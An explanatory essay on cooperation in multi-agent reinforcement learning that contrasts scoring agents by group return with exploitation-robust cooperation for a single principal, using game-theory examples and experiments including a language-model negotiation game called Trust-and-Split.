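# Collective Return or Exploitation-Robust Cooperation: What Should Multi-Agent Learning Research Aim For?

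## What are the two objectives, and how do they differ?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Research on cooperation in this field mainly studies either teams whose agents all share a single reward or mixed-motive settings, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, give an example of a mixed-motive setting. Automated crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites, and their combined traffic took some of the sites down. Each crawler had reason to download as fast as it could, but none of them could use a site that was down.

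The common standard for judging whether learning agents cooperate well is the group return, the sum of what all the agents earn. A rival standard takes the view of one principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, who controls only that agent. The principal wants an agent that cooperates with partners who reciprocate, loses little to partners who don't, and avoids outcomes that ruin everybody. The two standards often favour the same behaviour, and showing where they differ requires some game theory and a small table of payoffs.

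### Learning in a shared environment

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a separate reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) used a simple video game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples in a shared world. The state is the arrangement of agents and apples. An agent can move or fire a beam that removes the other agent for a while, but only apples bring reward. The agents learned to coexist when apples were plentiful and to fire at each other when apples were scarce. Agents with larger neural networks fired more often at every level of scarcity.

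A policy, written π, is an agent's rule for choosing actions: it assigns a probability to each action in each state, or after each history of play where the past matters. The return of agent *i* is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = expected value of rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + …

Here rᵢ(t) is the agent's reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The brackets on the left contain every agent's policy because an agent's return depends on what the others do. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this dependence. The others are learning too, so a policy that did well against a partner yesterday may do badly against the same partner tomorrow.

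*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent games by their reward functions. In a cooperative game, all agents share one reward. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. In the mixed case, a self-interested learner at a Nash equilibrium has no reason to change its policy alone, even when the agents could achieve a Pareto improvement by changing their policies together.

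### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest game with this trouble in it is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here, with the agent's own listed first, are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The conventional letters are T for the temptation to defect alone (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the game by the ordering T > R > P > S. Many writers add that R must be at least the average of T and S. That average is 2.5 here, so the players can't beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

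A player gets more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although mutual cooperation would triple both payoffs. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) divides the incentive to defect into greed (T − R) and fear (P − S), and this game has both. Current language models play the single round much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in four social dilemmas, including this one, and all six defected throughout.

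Repeating the game changes the problem because a player can respond to the partner's earlier moves. The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they would have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Experimenters therefore set a fixed probability that another round follows. This probability is mathematically equivalent to a discount factor, as John Nash pointed out in the early 1950s in comments on the first experiment with the game, so γ can stand for either.

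Four strategies come up often. Always-cooperate, the simplest unconditional cooperator, and always-defect, the simplest defector, ignore what the partner does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects in every later round. The results of the main pairings over ten rounds, without discounting, are as follows.

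| Agent | Partner | Agent's total | Partner's total | Group return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | Always-cooperate | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Always-cooperate | Always-defect | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always-defect | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Always-defect | Always-defect | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Grim trigger would score the same as tit-for-tat in every one of these pairings, but the two respond differently to a single defection. If the partner defects only in round three, tit-for-tat defects once in reply and then cooperates again, and both players finish on 29. Grim trigger keeps defecting for the rest of the game. Once its partner starts defecting too, both earn 1 a round until the end.

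Whether these strategies sustain cooperation depends on how much the players value future rewards. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is one half or more. Tit-for-tat needs a higher γ, because its partner can alternate between defecting and cooperating, collecting alternating rewards of 5 and 0. This beats steady cooperation unless γ is at least two thirds. At or above those thresholds, two grim triggers or two tit-for-tats are in equilibrium with each other. Two always-defectors are in equilibrium at any γ, but two always-cooperators never are, since either could defect and collect 5 every round.

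### Self-play and cross-play

The choice of test partner matters as much as the choice of score. In self-play, an agent is paired with copies of itself or partners from the same training run. In cross-play, it is paired with agents from separate runs, which is closer to what happens when agents built by two different companies first meet after release.

Results on the two tests can differ widely even where nobody gains by defecting. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use a game called asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players each pick a composer. If both pick Bach they get 4 and 1, if both pick Stravinsky they get 2 each, and if they pick differently they get nothing. Bach gives the larger total and Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, so there is a reasonable principle for choosing either. An agent that has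 settled on either composer does well with copies of itself, but two agents that have settled on different composers both get zero when paired.

The Center on Long-Term Risk reported this pattern for LOLA, a learning algorithm that accounts for how its own updates affect what its partner learns. LOLA agents from separate runs avoided the outcomes that are worse for both in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but often reached such outcomes in repeated Bach or Stravinsky. Tewolde and colleagues, who played every possible match-up of their language models, also found that cooperation sustained by repetition fell sharply when the co-players varied.

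### The two objectives, stated formally

The group-return objective treats all the policies as open to choice. Choose π₁, …, πₙ together so as to maximise

J₁(π₁, …, πₙ) + J₂(π₁, …, πₙ) + … + Jₙ(π₁, …, πₙ).

One direct way to train for collective return is to replace each agent's reward with the sum of everyone's rewards and then run an ordinary learning algorithm. Piche and colleagues include this as a comparison method. Economists call any rule that ranks outcomes for a whole group a welfare function, and they would call this sum a utilitarian one.

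For exploitation-robust cooperation the designer chooses π₁ only. With one partner, for simplicity, the objective comes to three requirements:

- Cooperation: with any partner from a class of reciprocating partners, J₁ + J₂ is close to the most the pair could earn.
- Security: with any partner at all, J₁ is at least v₁ − ε. Here ε is a small tolerance and v₁ is the security value, the return the agent can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. In symbols, v₁ is the maximum over π₁ of the minimum over π₂ of J₁(π₁, π₂).
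- Avoiding disaster: with the partners it is likely to meet, the probability of an outcome that is disastrous for all stays below some small bound.

The two objectives rank always-cooperate and tit-for-tat differently over ten rounds. In self-play, both have a group return of 60. Against a defector, always-cooperate has the higher group return, 50 to 23, because the defector gains more than the victim loses. Tit-for-tat ranks higher on the security requirement. An agent can guarantee itself 10 by always defecting. Tit-for-tat never gets less than 9 from any partner, while always-cooperate can get 0. Always-defect fully meets the security requirement but fails on cooperation, since it and a tit-for-tat partner score a joint 23 when 60 was possible.

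The difference in who gets to choose is an old one in the field. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) criticized researchers for conflating several goals and distinguished five. Two of them match the objectives here. In the first, a single designer divides control of a system among many local controllers, judges them by the value of their joint policy, and does not let them deviate from it. In the second, a designer asks how one agent should act to earn a high reward among agents of other kinds, some of which are also learning.

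That second designer can still influence the partner through what the agent's behaviour teaches it. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the row player always does better in any single round by playing Down. A column player who notices this will answer with Left, and the row player then earns 2 a round. If the row player keeps playing Up instead, the column player learns to answer with Right, and the row player earns 3. Conditional cooperation relies on the same effect. Tit-for-tat gives up a little in the first round so that an attentive partner will find cooperation worthwhile.

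*New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) sets three criteria for a learning algorithm, which are the nearest formal precursor of exploitation-robust cooperation. Against a chosen class of opponents, the algorithm should earn nearly as much as a best response would. Against any other opponent, it should earn at least about its security value. In self-play, it should do about as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates. The security criterion carries over to exploitation-robust cooperation unchanged, but the other two fit less well. The best response to an always-cooperator is to defect every time, which earns 50 points instead of 30, so an algorithm with always-cooperators in its target class has to exploit them. If the self-play criterion refers to equilibria of the single round, which is how the paper's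 own algorithm seems to satisfy it, two agents that always defect against each other meet it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. None of the three criteria covers disaster.

### When resisting exploitation and avoiding disaster pull apart

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can seek security with little risk of disaster. Defecting against a defector punishes them and is also the safe move, since it earns 1 where cooperating would earn 0. If both players defect, the outcome is poor but not disastrous.

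In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Greed is present because driving on beats swerving when the other driver swerves. Fear, measured as P − S, is negative because swerving is much better than driving on when the other driver doesn't swerve.

A driver who always swerves can never get less than −1, which is exactly the security value, and never crashes. But a partner that learns will soon drive straight at this driver every time. A driver who never swerves collects 1 from every partner that learns to give way, and −10 on meeting another of the same kind. Whether the habitual swerver counts as exploited depends on the partner. If the partner would have yielded to firmness, swerving cost the agent something. If it would never have yielded, swerving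 was the best response available. An agent usually can't tell which partner it faces until it has tried being firm, and trying is what risks the crash. (How to turn "exploited" into a number is a question with several competing answers.)

The same tension exists in richer games, wherever cooperation depends on a punishment policy, the policy an agent switches to when it judges that its partner has defected. Clifton describes the harshest kind, a generalisation of grim trigger in which the agent commits to driving its partner's return as low as it can. If both sides can see every defection with certainty, two such agents are in equilibrium and neither ever has to carry out the punishment. Clifton still calls it an extremely dangerous way to promote cooperation, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists punishment for a falsely detected defection among the possible causes of conflict. Leniency,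 however, can leave an agent open to exploitation. When Stastny and colleagues made their agents more flexible about which agreements they would accept, the agents cooperated more. They still faced a trade-off between cooperating robustly and avoiding exploitation, because a partner that expects flexibility has a reason to hold out for the terms it likes best.

### Where the contrast comes from

The emphasis on disaster comes largely from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that aims to prevent advanced AI from causing vast suffering. Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the organisation focuses on "cooperation failures", his term for destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. A 2021 overview of the organisation's work gives the aim as avoiding catastrophic conflict between AI systems, including systems that serve their own principals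 faithfully, and criticises the mainstream literature for studying games with only one obvious way to cooperate. The organisation's current *Research* page describes the 2020 agenda as still influential. Its work now centres on the personas that language models adopt and on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave all parties better off whatever their original strategies.

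The mainstream literature grew out of the study of games like Gathering. Leibo and colleagues named these games sequential social dilemmas because cooperating in them takes a learned course of behaviour rather than a single move. In their review of that literature, Du and colleagues describe a user who trains a whole group of agents and wants to maximise the collective good, one measure of which is the sum of rewards. They also write that an agent that will meet strangers must be able to reciprocate with like-minded partners and withstand attempts at exploitation.

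Recent work on training methods often pursues both objectives at once. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) set out to build an agent that pushes its partner towards cooperation and that free-riders cannot easily exploit. Piche and colleagues want agents that achieve high collective welfare but stop cooperating once they have evidence that their partner is not cooperating. Neither group lists avoiding mutual disaster as a separate goal. Morri and colleagues compare their agents with fully cooperative ones on social welfare and level of cooperation.

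## Why is cooperation usually scored by group return, and when is that right?

The line of research that made group return the standard score began with other measures. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) counted how often agents fired their beams in the Gathering game. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and both are rewarded if both are close when it is caught, so the researchers counted the wolves present at each capture. They wanted to describe how self-interested learners behave, so they didn't need an overall score.

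They did need payoffs to decide whether a video game counts as a social dilemma. They took policies that had learned to leave each other alone and policies that had learned to attack, matched them against each other, and put the returns in a payoff table like the Prisoner's Dilemma's. In that table, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating with a defector, and T for defecting against a cooperator. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if greed or fear gives a reason to defect. Both games were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

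### From four measures to one

Group return came in later the same year. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put a group of agents in a field of apples. Apples regrow faster where more of them are left, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues thought that no single number could adequately track such a system, so they used four:

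- Efficiency is the total reward of all the agents, divided by the length of the episode.
- Equality is 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ), where Rᵢ is the return of agent *i* and N is the number of agents. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality.
- Sustainability is the average time at which the agents collect their rewards. A late average means that the apples lasted.
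- Peace is the average number of agents in play at any moment.

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players have an equality of 1. When tit-for-tat plays always-defect, it earns 9 points and always-defect earns 14, so their equality is 0.89. When always-cooperate plays always-defect, it earns 0 points and always-defect earns 50, so their equality is 0.5, the lowest possible for two players when neither return is negative.

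The four measures moved in different directions during training. At first the agents moved at random and did well because apples were plentiful. After about 900 episodes they harvested so quickly that they emptied the field, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. Efficiency and sustainability then recovered to slightly above their starting levels, while peace steadily declined. The agents had learned to shoot each other, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment, so the apples lasted.

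*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) repeated the warning against relying on a single number, but renamed efficiency "collective return" and put it first. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gave the reasoning behind the shift. In a social dilemma, the total return is higher if everyone cooperates, so a higher total is a clear sign that the agents have learned to cooperate.

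Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, uses the average return of the agents under test instead of group return, so the returns of the strangers they play with don't count. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) calls this score "focal per-capita returns". Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) kept it in *Melting Pot 2.0*, which expanded the suite to over 50 games. One reason they give for not summing over all players is that the sum is always zero in zero-sum games, which the suite includes. This score is closer to the principal's view, but it also rewards taking advantage of strangers. Among always-cooperators, for example, always-defect would outscore tit-for-tat. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring what happens to the strangers' returns.

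Current work keeps much of this. *SocialJax* (2025) is a suite of nine social-dilemma environments rewritten to run faster. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) takes its social measures from Perolat and colleagues and adds the return of the worst-off agent. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) tests its agents on Cleanup and Harvest, the two games Hughes and colleagues used in 2018. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, go furthest from a plain sum. They still score the group as a whole, but they measure how well it holds up after a disruption. Their score is a harmonic mean that combines consumption, the remaining apples, inequality and how long agents go without food, so one very low value lowers the whole score sharply.

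### How researchers raise the total

Self-interested learners do badly in these games, and researchers have tried two kinds of remedy. Some methods change the signal an agent learns from, which changes its objective but not the rewards the game gives. Others transfer reward between agents, which changes what each one receives.

| Method | What it changes | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | What agents want | Normally every agent |
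| Inequity aversion | What agents want | Most of the group for guilt, one agent for envy |
| Social value orientation | What agents want | Tested in whole populations, whose members can differ |
| Social influence | What agents want | One agent or more |
| Gifting | What agents receive | Any agent willing to give |
| Formal contracts | What agents receive | Every agent, since one can veto |

Shared reward, where every agent receives the group's total or average, makes credit assignment hard. Du and colleagues point out that if one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same reward and can't tell from it which of them helped. Some agents then learn to idle while others work, a problem that *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) still lists as a drawback of sharing rewards. Agents may also lack access to each other's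 rewards, for example for privacy reasons.

For inequity aversion, Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. An agent's subjective reward is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α term is envy, a penalty when others earn more, and the β term is guilt, a penalty for earning more than others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with guilt that defects on a cooperator values the outcome at 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation once β exceeds 0.4, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But mutual defection, where both get 1 and neither incurs a guilt penalty, remains an equilibrium. In the video games, rewards arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues had agents compare running totals in which older rewards count for less.

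Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns no reward. In groups of five guilty agents, two did most of the cleaning and the group return was high. This required a large share of guilty agents, because others can exploit them. Envy worked best in Harvest, a version of the apple field in which agents can fine each other. A single envious agent could police the rest, so the field lasted. But each fine takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target, so the group lost much of its reward to fines.

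Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, sets a target for how reward should be divided between an agent and the others. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) expresses this division as an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between the actual angle and its target, which is 0° for a selfish agent, 45° for a prosocial one and 90° for an altruist. In a variant of Harvest, the mean collective return was 588 for selfish populations, 666 for prosocial ones and 1,553 for altruistic ones. In Cleanup, selfish and prosocial populations earned close to nothing and altruistic ones earned 564, but mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned 1,939.

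Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for influencing others. The bonus grows with the difference between another agent's action probabilities, given what the influencer just did, and the average of those probabilities over what the influencer might have done instead. In one run of Cleanup, a single influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when there were apples they couldn't see. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways.

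With gifting, agents remain selfish but can give each other reward. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added an action that rewards another agent and found that it could greatly improve learning in a game about a shared resource. In the zero-sum version, which *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses, the giver loses what the receiver gains, so a gift changes the group's total only if it changes somebody's behaviour. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) has each agent divide its reward between itself and the others, in shares that depend on its relationship with each of the others.

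A selfish agent has no reason to give unless it expects something back. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, note that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria and propose binding contracts instead. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and the rule takes effect if everyone accepts. Suppose a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes any defector transfer 2.5 to the other player. If both defect, the transfers cancel and each still gets 1. If only one defects, both end up with 2.5. A player now gets more by cooperating, whether its partner cooperates (3 rather than 2.5) or defects (2.5 rather than 1). Both players accept the contract because they each get 3 with it and would get only 1 without it.

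Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version. If the agents can see the full state of the game and have a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats maximises group return. The proof assumes that contracts are enforced automatically, so an agent can still defect after signing but can't avoid the payment it agreed to.

### The case for group return

Group return lets researchers compare very different methods on one scale. In Cleanup, they can compare agents that have a built-in guilt penalty with agents that sign contracts, without defining which actions count as cooperative. Such a definition is hard to write when cooperating takes hundreds of steps.

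The total also reflects something people care about. In Cleanup, a low total means the river is filthy and nobody eats. Jaques and colleagues observe that in Cleanup and Harvest, even the exploited agents earn more than they would if more of the group defected. When agents can transfer reward, they can also divide a larger total so that everyone gains. The contract theorem depends on this. A proposer can offer the others at least what they would get without a contract and keep the rest, so it does best by maximizing the total.

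The argument is strongest where one designer controls every agent and owns everything they earn, as with a fleet of warehouse robots. If one robot clears the aisles all day so that another can deliver more parcels, the owner loses nothing. No robot needs protection from the others, so the security requirement has no purpose inside the fleet. The designer can treat the whole fleet as a single decision-maker that controls many robots.

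Even when collective return is the best score, it may not be the best training signal. Hughes and colleagues measured it but chose not to train on it, partly because credit assignment gets harder as the number of agents grows.

### When one prosocial agent pays its own designer

A designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent's reward would seem to have no use for group return. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found an exception. In a Stag Hunt, each player can hunt a stag, which takes two, or forage alone:

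| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | 2, 2 | −g, 1 |
| Agent forages | 1, −g | 1, 1 |

Here g is the injury from facing the stag alone. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria. Both hunting is better for everyone, but hunting is risky because the partner might forage. If an agent believes its partner will hunt with probability p, hunting is worth 2p − g(1 − p) and foraging is worth 1, so it should hunt only if p is at least (1 + g)/(2 + g). With g = 2 this threshold is three quarters, so two selfish learners who each start out believing the other will hunt with probability one half will both forage, and will keep foraging.

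Now suppose one agent gives weight w to its partner's reward and 1 − w to its own. A failed hunt seems less bad to it, because the partner still got 1. Foraging while the partner hunts seems worse, because the partner loses by hunting alone. The threshold falls to (1 − w)(1 + g)/(2 + g), which is three eighths when w is one half and g is 2, so an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt or forage will now hunt.

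The prosocial agent's selfish partner sees it hunting and raises its own estimate. If that estimate passes three quarters before the prosocial agent gives up, the partner starts hunting too, and from then on both earn 2 instead of 1. The prosocial agent's designer, who counts only the agent's actual reward, is then better off.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this by pairing a prosocial "teacher" with a selfish "learner", both initially untrained. In the matrix game, these pairs learned to hunt together more often than two selfish learners. In three grid games with a similar structure, making one agent prosocial raised that agent's own reward. In one of these games, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both players 2 points.

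The result depends on the payoffs and requires a partner that can learn. In a Stag Hunt, a selfish partner that has learned to hunt has no reason to stop, since foraging beside a hunter earns 1 instead of 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating, so a selfish learner facing an agent that always cooperates will learn to defect, and the agent's designer gets 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly keep w at one half or below, so that an agent gives up its own reward only when that raises the total.

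### What the total leaves out

Players can split the same group return in very different ways. In the contract example, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, compared with 1 without a contract. The proposer can therefore charge a signing fee of almost 2, which leaves the proposer with nearly 5 points and the other player with just over 1. Group return is still at its maximum of 6, but the proposer gets nearly all of the gain. Christoffersen and colleagues accept this for a robot fleet but call it clearly unfair in other settings.

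Training agents on collective return can also produce lopsided roles. McKee and colleagues found that their all-altruist populations, despite high totals, were less equal than most others, with the rewards going to a small part of the population. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, trained four agents on collective return in Cleanup. One agent learned to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned, and the Gini coefficient was 0.56. In their method, each agent works out how to improve its own return and how to improve the group's. When the two changes conflict, the agent improves whichever return is lower, leaving out any part of the change that would harm the other. This cut the Gini coefficient to 0.22 with a similar average return.

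Sharing returns more equally can lower the total. Kim and Sycara also used a coin game in which either player gains 1 point from any coin, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. They made 15 of every 16 coins green. The total is highest when each player takes only their own colour, which leaves the red player with almost nothing. To even out the returns, the green player has to let red take green coins, and each one leaves the pair's total 2 points lower than if green had taken it. Kim and Sycara therefore score methods by the average return, the geometric mean and the smallest return, which give increasing weight to the worst-off agent. Choosing any of these welfare functions, including the plain sum, is a value judgement.

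Adding players' returns also requires a common unit. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, Bach has the larger total, 5 to 4. If the second player's designer had written all of its rewards three times as large, the payoffs would be 4 and 3 for Bach and 2 and 6 for Stravinsky. Stravinsky would then have the larger total, 8 to 7, even though the players' situation would be the same. One designer can set the units for a whole fleet, but designers working for different principals would have to agree on them.

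Finally, a high total is imperfect evidence of cooperation, because a group can sometimes earn more by cooperating less. Suppose the temptation payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 7 instead of 5. Two players who always cooperate get 30 each over ten rounds. If they take turns defecting, they get 35 each, although they cooperate only half the time. The condition 2R > T + S excludes such games by definition, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) imposes it on each player separately in games where the players' payoffs differ, but real interactions need not satisfy it. In Cleanup, too, a group in which everyone cleaned all day would have a clean river but no reward.

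These cases favour group return over a count of cooperative acts. The apple field, however, is a problem for group return, because the total there recovered when the agents began shooting each other. A high total also doesn't show whether any agent could do better by defecting. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* describes the cooperation in its experiments as the outcome of joint optimisation, not an equilibrium among individually rational agents. That is acceptable while one designer controls all the agents, but an agent with a different principal would have a reason to defect.

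## How does training for group return produce agents that others exploit?

An agent trained on the group's total reward tends to keep cooperating with a partner that defects. The total counts the partner's gain as much as the agent's loss, so giving way to a defector can raise the agent's score. Its training partners share this reward and soon stop defecting, so the weakness doesn't show until the agent meets a partner that serves someone else's interests.

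### Why the learner never learns to withdraw cooperation

Adding up the two players' payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows what such an agent learns from:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 6 | 5 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating now scores higher whatever the partner does. Against a defector, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 point but raises the partner's from 1 to 5, so the total rises by 3.

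A smaller weight on the partner's reward doesn't help in this game. Suppose the agent maximises its own reward plus w times its partner's. It will cooperate with a cooperator only if 3 + 3w is at least 5, so w must be at least two thirds. It will defect against a defector only if 1 + w is at least 5w, so w must be at most one quarter. No weight satisfies both conditions. Between the two thresholds, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, which is the opposite of reciprocating.

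Agents can play tit-for-tat in a repeated game, but training on the summed reward gives them no reason to. Tit-for-tat earns the same total as always cooperating in self-play, and a lower total against a defector. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) also notes that training both agents on the collective return in the repeated game leads them to always cooperate. Reciprocity requires a policy under which the partner earns the most for itself by cooperating.

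They also proved that one form of self-play amounts to sharing rewards, even though the agent is nominally maximising its own return. A single network π plays both seats, and each update adjusts the moves in both seats to raise the return of seat one. Call the moves a and b and the returns R₁ and R₂. The update follows the expected value of

R₁ · (∇log π(a) + ∇log π(b)),

where ∇log π(a) is the change to the network that makes move a more likely. In a symmetric game the seats are interchangeable, so R₁ · ∇log π(b) has the same expected value as R₂ · ∇log π(a). The whole expression therefore equals the expected value of (R₁ + R₂) · ∇log π(a), which is training on the sum. If the update instead adjusts each seat's moves only for that seat's return, the training is selfish.

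Training agents with selfish partners may not be enough to stop them from being exploited. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had agents divide a pool of items, with each agent knowing only what the items were worth to itself. In some runs they trained one selfish agent against a community of ten, of which one or five learned from the summed reward. The community members played only against the selfish agent. Even so, those trained on the summed reward let it take between 76% and 100% of the most it could earn, and at least 95% whenever it could tell its partners apart by a name tag.

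### The Trust-and-Split experiment

Piche and colleagues measured the effect in language models with a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of each round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players send each other one message, then simultaneously claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players then see the hands and the claims, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it in the next round.

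The players earn the largest total when they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. That player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, but over many rounds each is the higher-valuing player equally often, so each earns an average of 50 a round. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

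Piche and colleagues trained one version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on its own reward and another on the sum of both players' rewards. They repeated the training with eight random seeds and played 256 games per seed for each pairing. The average rewards per round follow, with the group return added for this report.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward | Group return |
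|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Summed reward | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |

The agents trained on summed rewards lost more than they would have by simply being honest. An agent that claimed all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing hand would average 25 against a partner that always claimed everything. These agents averaged 17.5, which means they got at most 3.5 coins per round even when they held the winning hand, so they must often have claimed less than they could.

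In self-play, agents trained on summed rewards earn a group return of 99.8 out of a possible 100, while selfish agents earn 55.0. Training on summed rewards is therefore better for a designer who controls both players, but a principal who controls only one does better with a selfish agent, whichever type the partner is. Against a selfish partner, a selfish agent earns its principal 27.5, compared with 17.5 for an agent trained on summed rewards. Against a partner trained on summed rewards, the returns are 50.6 and 49.9. Two principals choosing how to train their agents are thus in a Prisoner's Dilemma themselves.

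Greed contributes little to this dilemma, because an agent gains only 0.7 points a round by exploiting a cooperator. A selfish agent takes most of its extra coins on rounds when it has the losing hand, and each of those coins is worth 1 point to it and 10 to its partner. Fear contributes much more, at 10 points a round.

Testing against outsiders wouldn't correct the ranking if the score were still group return. When an agent trained on summed rewards replaces one agent in a selfish pair, the total rises from 55.0 to 68.1, so the replacement would count as an improvement even though the new agent's principal gets 10 points a round less than before.

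A partial weight might work better here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By the same calculation, any w between about 0.02 and 0.43 would favour the cooperative policy against cooperative partners and the selfish one against selfish partners. The agent would still have to meet both kinds of partner in training and learn to tell them apart. Piche and colleagues tried only the full sum and a weight of zero, then used a different training method, Advantage Alignment, to get cooperation that is harder to exploit.

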